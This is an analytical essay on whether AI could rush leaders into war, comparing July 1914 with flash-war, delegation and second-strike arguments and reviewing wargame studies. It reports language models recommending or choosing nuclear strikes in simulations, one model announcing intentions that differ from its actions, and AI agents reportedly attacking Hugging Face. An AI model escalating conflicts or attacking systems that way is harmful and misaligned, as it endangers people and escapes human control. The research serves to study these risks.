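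His remedy was second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government with missiles in hardened silos or submarines could follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." Kennedy had made the same point in his December interview. He mentioned a false alarm in which the rising moon had appeared on radar as a group of missiles, and said that the Polaris submarines alone allowed the United States to wait and make sure.

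Schelling's history is less reliable than his theory. He wrote that a government could not stop a mobilization once it had started, and that Russia could not have turned a partial mobilization into a full one. But the Tsar stopped one on 29 July. Russia went from partial to general mobilization the next day, though this was too soon after the partial one began to test Schelling's second claim. He also assumed that speed favoured the attacker, whereas in the autumn of 1914 trains mostly helped defenders. His argument about bombers does not depend on the railways, so 1914 illustrates it but does little to prove it.

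Schelling also saw a case against too much stability. If leaders did not fear that small wars could get out of hand, they might start more of them. He used the analogy of a canoe, which can be safer than a rowboat because its passengers sit still.

### The nuclear debates of the 1980s

Interest in 1914 revived when the United States and the Soviet Union were again arguing about first strikes. Van Evera (1984) ended his article on the cult of the offensive with conclusions for American policy, and Snyder put both 1914 and 1984 in his title. Steven Miller wrote in his introduction to a collection of such essays that the disaster of 1914 "continues to haunt the contemporary security debate" (quoted by the bookseller Powell's).

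Paul Bracken, a defence analyst, compared the alerts of his own time with the mobilizations of 1914. According to The New York Review of Books, his book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* described how the links between warning systems and weapons had tightened over twenty years. A burst of Soviet radio traffic could put American forces on alert, Soviet sensors would detect that alert, and each side would keep reacting to the other. Bracken thought this was "precisely what happened in Europe in 1914". The comparison roughly fits the last days of July, except that Bethmann Hollweg held the German army back for a time. Bracken feared that a machine-driven alert would allow no such delay.

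The reviewer went further, writing that the railways had carried Europe into war. He cited a Russian general as saying "at the time" that one had only to press a button and the state would run like clockwork towards war, but the general was almost certainly Dobrorolsky, writing years later. The reviewer allowed two or three days for the plans of 1914 to unfold and perhaps twenty minutes for a nuclear war, though the French and German armies needed about ten days to assemble.

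The comparison also influenced policy. General William Odom, a military adviser in the Carter White House, had read Sidney Fay's *The Origins of the World War* (1928), and American war planning reminded him of it. Under the nuclear plan of the early 1970s, a president facing an attack had little choice but to launch 70 to 80 per cent of the country's explosive power or do nothing. Moltke had given the Kaiser much the same choice. In 1980 Carter's government adopted Presidential Directive 59, which added more limited options.

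Bracken doubted that giving a president more options would work, because the president needs communications to choose among them. In an exercise that simulated a Soviet attack on American command centres, the president lost contact with his forces. Similarly, more plans would not have helped the Kaiser if his orders could not reach the railway section.

### Gavin on railways and cyber weapons

By 2017, when Gavin compared the railways with cyber weapons, he could draw on decades of new research on 1914. He found four similarities:

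- Both mainly help other forces. A hacker can disable an enemy's command system but cannot occupy a country.
- Both began as civilian technologies that transformed the economy, and governments can find it hard to separate peaceful from military uses.
- Both tie countries more closely together, which can give them a stake in peace but also more causes of friction.
- Both compress space and time, so they can put more pressure on leaders in a crisis.

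He considered the differences just as important.

| | Railways | Cyber weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | rivals can see and count lines and rolling stock | mostly software, so rivals can hardly measure them before use |
| Rigidity | fixed routes, and movements that are hard to change | attackers can adapt them during a conflict |
| Attribution | everyone knows where a train came from | an attacker may stay anonymous |
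| Ownership | the clearest expression of state power | private groups can use them too |

Some of these contrasts were less sharp in 1914. Rivals could count Russia's tracks but still misread its preparations. Joffre's rail movements before the Marne were fairly flexible, and private companies owned most of the French railways and all the British ones. The clearest difference is in identifying the attacker. Governments in 1914 knew whose army was crossing their borders, but a country whose radar screens go blank in a crisis might blame the wrong enemy or assume that an attack has begun.

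Gavin, who blames political rivalries for the First World War, thinks cyber weapons are unlikely to cause a war by themselves. He still believes Europe might have contained the 1914 crisis with better institutions. Governments could move troops faster than they could share and assess information, and they often withheld it from their allies, or even their own ministers. He imagines a Europe with a United Nations where rivals could talk, a NATO where allies could coordinate, and a National Security Council in each capital where generals had to show their plans to ministers.

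The last of these would probably have made the most difference. Such a council might have told Bethmann Hollweg about Liège in time and asked why Germany was dropping its eastern plan. A forum for talks would have done less, because Vienna did not want the mediation Grey offered.

### The trouble with analogies

Gavin shares historians' doubts about comparing events a century apart, since so much else differs between them. He also points out that many political scientists still base their view of 1914 on Fischer's contested work. But he accepts that people will reason from analogies whatever historians think. Following Ernest May and Richard Neustadt, two scholars who taught officials to use history, he suggests that people might as well be taught to do it safely.

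One precaution is to check whether the lesson would still hold if the historical account changed. Van Evera offered 1914 as evidence for his theory, so Lieber's claim that German officers expected a long war weakens that theory. Schelling's theory doesn't depend on 1914 as evidence.

American Heritage's *The 1914 Analogy*, a Cold War column, lists about twenty similarities between 1914 and its own time, including terrorism, rising prices and unreliable allies, but does not mention railways. A list that long could fit many periods. The column names one difference, that the great powers no longer wanted a major war. In *Slithering into War*, the military historian van Creveld makes a related objection to Taylor, who expected another crisis like 1914 to bring a third world war. Van Creveld argues that before nuclear weapons, a losing country did not risk the annihilation of most of its people.

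Governments also had mass armies and railway timetables in the earlier crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans, which did not lead to a general European war. An analyst who studies only July 1914 therefore cannot tell whether the railways made war more likely.

A United States Institute of Peace paper cites an essay by the military historian Eliot Cohen, who called the 1962 Cuban missile crisis unrepresentative of other post-war crises. Cohen argued that the success left the advisers to both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson overconfident, which helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War.

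## Why do some analysts expect AI to rush leaders into war?

Analysts who expect AI to rush leaders into war usually argue from a stock-market crash, Cold War false alarms and the theory of first strikes. Few start from July 1914, but like Taylor they think a technology can reduce the time leaders have to decide, and they describe several ways AI could do this. Machines might fight one another before anyone can intervene. Governments that fear being slower than their rivals might hand decisions to machines in advance. AI might also reveal where a country hides the nuclear weapons it keeps for retaliation, giving both sides a reason to strike first.

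### Flash war

A flash war is fighting that automated systems start or escalate faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices in New York collapsed and computerized high-frequency trading played an essential part. Nathan Leys, then a law student at Yale, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) that such crashes are thought to happen when trading programs sell in response to one another's sales, in a loop so fast that nobody notices until it is over.

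Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) describes a slower loop, in which two booksellers' programs drove the Amazon price of a textbook on flies above $23.6 million in April 2011. One program always charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.9983 times the first one's, so each full round multiplied the price by about 1.268. From an assumed starting price of $100, the programs would have needed about fifty-two rounds to reach $23.6 million. At one round a day, someone had seven weeks to notice, but at one round a second they would have had less than a minute. If the first program had added less than 0.17 per cent to its rival's price, the price would have drifted down instead.

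Two armies' automated systems could enter a similar loop if each answered the other's moves with a slightly stronger one. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how this might happen with weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator:

1. In a severe crisis, two states station swarms of armed drones close to each other.
2. Each swarm's software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive.
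3. The software mistakes sun glint for a rocket flame, or a drone malfunctions or turns unexpectedly.
4. The swarm evades or fires, and the software on the other side reacts to that.
5. The exchange grows into a war, or into a worse one, before commanders understand how it began.

Neither side could rehearse with the enemy's software. Leys adds that a more adaptable weapon would easily beat a perfectly predictable one, so engineers have a reason to leave in some unpredictability. Experience would not help much either, because each side would keep replacing its systems.

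Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too far, stopped the 2010 stock market flash crash. Altmann and Sauer point out that an authority can enforce such rules on a stock exchange, but no authority above states can do the same for them. During the Cold War, states relied on people to stop escalation. Warning systems reported attacks that turned out to be sunlight reflected off clouds or a training tape loaded by accident. Officers had time to check these reports because a ballistic missile took ten to thirty minutes to arrive.

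Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed circuit breakers in war in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He said there is "no rough way to call timeout". He imagines a front line where thousands of drones on each side respond to one another while commanders watch like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not the play. In 2017 the retired US general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain wrote of "hyperwar", in which AI makes most decisions and the time between observing and acting nearly vanishes. According to Scharre, some Chinese scholars call the point at which war outruns human control a "battlefield singularity".

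Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to opponents who both have autonomous weapons. They expect these weapons to spread easily, because software is easy to copy or steal and sensors made for self-driving cars have become cheap. Leys expects the best ones to spread slowly because they are so complex. This disagreement matters a great deal for small wars but much less for a war between great powers, which could build the weapons in any case.

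The comparison with share trading is weaker than it looks, because a trade is complete once computers have exchanged messages, while a drone still has to fly to its target. Only cyber and electronic attacks happen at close to the speed of share trading. They could still set off a wider war if, for example, one side's hacking program got into a nuclear command network and the other side took this for the start of an attack.

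Soldiers are also cautious about automation. Warships have had defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically since at least the 1980s, but Scharre says militaries have rarely used these automated modes in combat. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly aircraft. The think tank CNAS (2021) expected military use of AI to be "limited and incremental" in the near term, and Scharre thinks a machine-run front is several decades away. But he sees a danger in a crisis even with less advanced technology. A captain on a blockade line can follow an order to defend his ship without starting a war, even if he isn't sure what the order means. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences as a captain would, and he thinks they would have made the Cuban missile crisis more brittle.

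### Handing over decisions in advance

Requiring a person to approve every shot slows a weapon down. The Phalanx, a gun that protects US Navy ships, can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself, because the ship could be lost while waiting for a crew member's approval. Leys expects the pressure to remove human approval to spread as weapons get faster, until a human supervisor is useless or even a danger to his own side. He calls autonomy "both a cause and effect of the increasing speed of warfare", because each army that automates gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

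Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, as saying in March 2016 that the United States would let machines decide only where events move too fast for humans to react, as in cyber warfare. But he admitted that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force the United States to reconsider. Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed". He often hears American officers say that humans should stay in control, and he thinks they mean it, but he also thinks that what works on the battlefield will decide the matter.

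Work worried that an enemy could make worse decisions than the Americans and still win by making them sooner. Peter Roberts of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, was sceptical, saying in RUSI's *Autonomous weapons* that AI systems will make bad decisions too, "just faster". Whether that helps or ruins the side using them probably depends on the task. Firing at an incoming missile a second too early wastes an interceptor, while misreading an enemy's intentions could start a war.

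The political scientist Michael Horowitz has extended the argument to nuclear weapons. In a talk summarized in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he argued that autonomous weapons could upset deterrence because they are faster and under less human control. He published an article under the same title in 2019 and returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). If AI speeds up ordinary warfare, leaders may fear losing, or being killed in an early strike, before they can make a reasoned decision about their nuclear weapons. They could protect themselves by adopting launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land, or pre-delegation, which means authorizing commanders beforehand to fire without a further order. Both measures speed up a launch by leaving people less time to check whether the attack is real.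 Horowitz adds that hurried people rely on quick, intuitive judgments and are more likely to defer to an algorithm.

The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter, without AI. Accounts disagree on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to most, it would have contacted the general staff when it detected a nuclear attack and, if nobody answered, passed launch authority to local commanders.

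A false alarm one night in September 1983 shows what a person can add. The Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, knew that the satellites were new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. He put the chance of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model might take the stakes into account and infer for itself why an attack with five missiles made no sense. Her objection to the comparison with older software is fair, but Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, since there is no large record of real ones, and that an enemy might trick or hack it.

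Horowitz also makes the best case against the delegation argument. Leaders dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate, and soldiers want full control over weapons that can destroy cities. The American military tests its systems strictly, and doubts about whether it can validate AI are already slowing adoption. War plans that include nuclear weapons already account for a quick conventional defeat. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" in both informing and carrying out the president's decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons.

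These promises do not cover the conventional weapons that would set the pace of a war. According to Scharre, American officers commonly believe that a human should stay in the loop for those weapons, but this is not official policy. A president could therefore keep the final say over nuclear weapons and still have to decide in a hurry because faster drones and missiles were destroying his army. The Kaiser likewise had the final say in 1914, when he signed Germany's mobilization order himself.

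Horowitz expects that the surer a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to gamble on AI. On this reasoning, North Korea or Pakistan would find automation more tempting than the United States would. The known cases fit this pattern so far. Russia has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, the Poseidon, though experts dispute whether it exists, while the US Air Force planned to keep a crew on its new B-21 bomber. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's claim about retaliation, along with the warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory. Horowitz also says autocrats who fear a coup may like weapons that a few loyal operators can control. Still, he says nobody has enough evidence to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

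### Finding the weapons kept for retaliation

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, lets a government wait in a crisis. It depends partly on weapons that move, such as submarines and missiles launched from lorries. Horowitz describes how AI might make these weapons easier to find. Drones could watch the roads for weeks, and algorithms could combine their pictures with other intelligence quickly enough to follow each launcher almost live. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. A government that believed its enemy could do this might fire its missiles in a crisis rather than lose them.

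In the earlier example of the premium on haste, striking first looked better once the chance of an enemy attack passed 60 per cent. If tracking let the government destroy more of the enemy's missiles and halved its expected loss from striking first, the threshold would fall to 30 per cent. The enemy could see this and would have more reason to strike before it lost its missiles.

Horowitz's main objection is that finding a launcher is much easier than destroying it. The tracker has to pass on the location, someone has to order the strike, and the weapon has to arrive. If a ballistic missile took ten to thirty minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour would travel 5 to 15 kilometres in that time. The attacker would also have to hit nearly every launcher at about the same time. If there were fifty launchers, and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one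 independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. On average, two or three would survive to fire at its cities.

Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones are small and carry little power, and they cannot easily transmit what they find through water. Even following British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take more sensors than current batteries and electronics allow. Horowitz concedes that his objections depend on the pace of progress. The risk grows if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts expect.

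Altmann and Sauer think the mere possibility of a disarming strike could be dangerous, even if an attacker had little confidence that it would succeed, because it would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous and distrustful. The calculation above should discourage a sensible attacker, but the country that owns the launchers cannot be sure that its enemy has made the same calculation.

Altmann and Sauer also expect swarms to make surprise attacks more attractive in general. Drones put no pilots at risk, can be cheap, and can come from many directions at once, which makes them hard to stop. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 tiny Perdix drones, and fighter jets have released such swarms in flight. Each drone could carry only a few hundred grams, but that is enough to kill a political leader or damage a radar antenna. Altmann and Sauer admit that governments don't necessarily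 use cheap weapons more often, but they worry that the combination of low cost, low risk and poor defences would reward whoever attacked first.

### Who invokes 1914

Kissinger came closest to linking the railways to AI in an article that *The Spectator* published in December 2022 as *How to avoid another world war* and his website carries as *The Push for Peace*. It opens with the First World War. He wrote that Europe's leaders had created two alliances whose strategies became "linked by their respective schedules for mobilisation", so that a murder in Sarajevo could grow into a general war. After a long passage on Ukraine, he turned to autonomous weapons that can identify and target threats by themselves and are "thus in a position to start their own war". He asked how leaders could keep control when computers prescribe strategy. He did not mention trains, and he left readers to connect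 the schedules of 1914 with the computers.

Kissinger drew a different comparison in a May 2023 interview with *The Economist*, which Bove quotes. He said the United States and China were in "the classic pre-World War I situation" because neither side had much room for political concessions and any disturbance could lead to catastrophe. His point was about diplomacy, not speed. He listed AI with mutually assured destruction as a reason why this was "not a normal circumstance", so he saw AI as one of the things that made the present unlike 1914. Four years earlier, he had told an audience at MIT that AI would be harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons because "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", as reported in MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019).

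In *Just How Likely Is Another World War?* (2014), the political scientist Graham Allison used 1914 to make a point about judgment. He retold the story of Bethmann Hollweg's "if we only knew" and wrote that Kennedy changed what he was inclined to do at several moments in 1962 to avoid repeating the mistakes of 1914. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and Allison asked whether AI could erode the nuclear deterrents on which the world order rests. That question is closer to the surveillance argument than to Taylor's.

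Peter Harris, a much less prominent writer than Kissinger, makes the most explicit comparison in *A Response to Henry Kissinger Part II*, an online essay published after Kissinger's death. Citing Taylor, he argues that the complexity and speed of the railways helped to bring on the war. He says railways shortened the time between the declaration of war and the fighting, which left little room for a last attempt at peace. He concludes that AI weapons will bring on wars too, because they are faster and act on their own. His sequence is wrong for 1914, because Russia ordered general mobilization two days before Germany declared war on it, and the time for diplomacy ran out before any great power declared war on another. He also quotes Taylor's phrase that the trains rolled "remorselessly and inevitably", but the Tsar had stopped a general mobilization with a telephone call.

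Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that AI could make leaders overconfident. It argues that Germany's leaders believed their excellent railways and strong industry gave them a formula for beating France quickly, and that AI might similarly lead a future government to believe it could win by striking at an enemy's leaders. Its other examples include Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, the American invasion of Iraq and Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022. The German case is less clear than this suggests, because many German planners feared a long war and gambled anyway. The commentary also omits Prussia's quick victories by rail in 1866 and 1870, though it grants that rapid victories sometimes happen. Overconfidence needs a different remedy from haste, because a government that expects an easy win starts a war on purpose, and more time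 to think would help only if it used the time to doubt its plan.

General Groen, by contrast, used 1914 to argue for moving faster when he made his remark about lancers and machine guns. Horowitz mentions the First World War only to show how slowly navies adopted the submarine, which an inventor had offered to the British Admiralty ninety-nine years earlier.

Some recent warnings about AI follow a pattern like that of July 1914 without mentioning it. In United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026), the AI researcher Tshilidzi Marwala describes a program that estimates a 70 per cent chance of enemy attack and moves forces to a defensive footing. The enemy's program detects the move, treats it as a sign of attack and raises its own alert, which appears to confirm the first forecast. Russian and German officers did much the same with troop trains and intelligence reports, over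 days instead of seconds. Marwala recommends "deliberate friction", compulsory checks that slow a system down before anyone acts on its output. Russia had a similar check in 1914. The first order for general mobilization needed three ministers' signatures, which delayed it until the Tsar had changed his mind.

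## What does the evidence show about AI, speed and escalation?

Most of the evidence on whether AI would rush leaders into war comes from simulated crises. In some, researchers have language models such as ChatGPT play heads of government. In others, officers, officials or members of the public receive advice from an AI or face an opponent that uses one. The wars in Ukraine and Iran provide some evidence of how fast armies now find their targets. Very few of these studies vary how long leaders have to decide, which matters most for a comparison with 1914.

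### Language models as leaders

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight invented nations, all run by copies of the same model. Each game lasted fourteen turns, and each turn stood for a day. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a quiet world, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination of model and starting point ten times.

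The paper scores each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, with 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation and 28 for violence. A nation that postured twice in a day and escalated once without violence scored 20. In the quiet world, GPT-3.5's average rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156 per cent, which the paper misreports as 256. Every model's average was higher at the end than at the start, though most of these rises were not statistically significant.

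Escalation scores could rise without violence. GPT-4 averaged 9.78 in the quiet scenario, where it never chose a violent action. Neither GPT-4 nor Claude 2 used nuclear weapons in any game, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

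Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and all five models are long out of date. No human teams played the same game for comparison. Since each turn always stood for one day, the results also can't show how time pressure would have changed the outcomes.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) added deadlines to simulated crises. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model received the other's choice before making its own.

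Nine of the 21 games had no deadline, though none could run beyond forty turns. The other twelve had a deadline before turn forty, and the players knew it. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Games won against other models | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

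GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Payne measured escalation on a scale where nuclear alerts and posturing began at 125, tactical nuclear weapons use began at 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. In a typical game without a deadline, GPT-5.2 peaked at 175. With a deadline, it typically reached 900, and it crossed the tactical threshold every time. Claude typically reached about 850 in both kinds of game, so the deadline did not make it more aggressive, though it did make it less successful.

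Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but the simulation, which sometimes replaced a choice with a harsher one to imitate accidents, changed it to all-out war.

These results are suggestive, but they come from few games. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, that would happen about 3 per cent of the time (28 of 924 possible arrangements). Payne also concedes that he wrote the deadlines into the scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the story. The games with deadlines included one about a regime's survival and one about fear of a first strike, either of which might push a player to extremes without a deadline.

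The models had as much time to think near a deadline as at any other point, because they went through the same stages every turn. The deadline only fixed a point after which the losing side could not recover. That side's position was closer to that of Germany, which feared Russia's growing strength, than to that of a president with a few minutes to judge a radar warning.

The rules favoured escalation too. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a big enough lead won the game. This may partly explain why no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, and why opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves. Live Science's headline, *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, is correct if tactical weapons count, since at least one side used them in 95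 per cent of the games. Live Science noted that Payne's findings had not been peer reviewed.

### Later tests

Two papers from August 2026 tested more models on nuclear decisions, but neither repeated Payne's comparison of games with and without deadlines.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision as adviser to a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest over a resource. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions said the leadership expected to win. Touchent ran each version of the scenario thirty times per model and language. In English, GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when its side was already certain to win. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

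GPT-5.2's result fits Payne's finding that the model became aggressive when a game was about to end. But Touchent tested only last rounds, so the cause could equally be the lack of any risk.

Another of Touchent's results shows that writing out more reasoning does not necessarily make a model more restrained. When he told Claude Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English, its launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When he kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent, so the language of the reasoning mattered a great deal. However, a model generating a page of text is not equivalent to a cabinet deliberating for a day.

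*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on scenarios involving real countries. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers.

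Part of the gap between that result and Payne's 95 per cent comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games lasted almost sixteen turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of the games would have included it. Payne's rule that escalation wins territory probably accounts for much of the rest, since Jensen and colleagues gave their models nothing to win.

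In some versions of the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Nuclear choices became more common in three of the eight models. The added sentences are a kind of pressure, but the researchers didn't vary the time available.

The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, an official could not be sure that the same model would give the same advice if asked again.

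An essay in War on the Rocks objects to calling such experiments wargames, because wargaming is a way of studying how people think under strategic conditions. On this view, Payne's results are direct evidence about language models but not about presidents. That limit is fair, though a president who takes advice from a model has reason to know how it behaves. People may also behave differently from models in the same situation. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame in which the models' answers could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts.

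### Experiments with people

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a wargame with human players and imaginary autonomous weapons, set in a future conflict in East Asia. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines, which could make an accident more likely.

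This experiment comes closer to the flash-war argument than the other human experiments described here. But it was a single game, and the machines' behaviour depended on what the organizers assumed about them. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios and testing new weapons for their potential to escalate a conflict.

Rivera and colleagues cite older evidence that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. One explanation, which did not involve speed, was that the computer models left out harms of war that are hard to count, such as moral ones.

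Survey experiments can include many more people than wargames can. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked American national-security practitioners what they would do in an imaginary crisis between states. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, AI use by friendly forces and AI use by rival forces each had a significant effect on their decisions. A survey can show that AI changes people's choices, but it is a poor test of whether AI would leave them less time to choose in a real crisis.

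In another experiment, Christopher Whyte, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, put emergency managers and national-security professionals through simulated attacks. According to the VCU Wilder School, they were more hesitant and doubted their abilities more when an AI ran the whole attack than when human hackers did, with or without AI help. Leaders who hesitate may run out of time, which is a different danger from acting too soon.

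Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If officers approve whatever an AI recommends, having a person in the loop adds little, however long the decision takes. Horowitz and Kahn tested for this bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After most answers, a supposed AI or human analyst gave a recommendation, which could be wrong, and participants could change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more.

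For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin then gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answer after a recommendation in 14 per cent of cases and the civilians in 23 per cent. (The paper also gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but the cadets switched roughly 40 per cent less often by either measure.) Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets, but they were nearly twice as likely to switch when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training.

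Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, though they admit they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, who did hardly better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. Timing may also have mattered, since the cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

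The test put participants under time pressure, giving them ten seconds for some pictures and seven for others. But the difficulty of a round also depended on how much of the aircraft they could see, so the results don't show the effect of the time limit alone. Identifying an aircraft is also very different from deciding whether to go to war.

People can also err by ignoring a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and decided the aircraft was hostile. By contrast, the Patriot batteries that hit friendly aircraft in 2003 operated with too little human judgment. Adding a person does not reliably prevent mistakes when there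 are only minutes or seconds to decide.

### The pace of war in Ukraine and Iran

Armies already use AI for decision support. The software combines information from many sensors and suggests targets or courses of action, which a person can accept or reject. Kahn and colleagues name three such Ukrainian systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva. Their use shows that this software has reached the front, but not how much it speeds up firing.

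Kahn and colleagues make more specific claims about the American system, Maven. They write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to cut the time needed for accurate targeting "by a factor of 100", and that twenty people did work comparable to that of a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two thousand divided by twenty is 100, so the figure may well describe the saving in staff, not time. An army that needs fewer people can attack more targets at once, but each decision may take as long as before.

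The American command for the Middle East reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran. Senior commanders received information for decisions in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Kahn and colleagues consider Maven a key reason why American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short period. Their account relies on press reports and covers how quickly information reached commanders, not how carefully they examined it.

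Israel's use of AI in Gaza shows that commanders have some choice about the pace of attacks. Early reports claimed that people had only seconds to approve a target suggested by Lavender, a program that searched databases for suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept. A commander who demanded more certainty would have had to spend longer on each target or attack fewer.

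None of these accounts shows that political decisions sped up as well. Software that finds targets faster can shorten a campaign that a government has already ordered, but it does not by itself make the government order the campaign sooner. Faster targeting may put more pressure on the attacked country's leaders, who could lose most of their air defences before they have agreed on a reply. Neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so neither war shows how governments would behave if both sides had them.

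According to *Computer says, "war"?* (2026), existing AI systems will influence state decisions on whether and when to wage war, and early signs of this are already visible. That influence would not necessarily make decisions faster. A minister might use an AI summary to decide sooner or to ask for more time.

Finding out who is responsible for an attack can also take longer than the attack itself. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took until 20 July to find that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack.

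### The missing crisis

Nobody has studied a crisis between nuclear powers in which both sides used AI. The wars involve real leaders and real consequences, but not two nuclear-armed governments whose AI systems affect each other's choices. Payne's games simulated two nuclear powers but had no human players.

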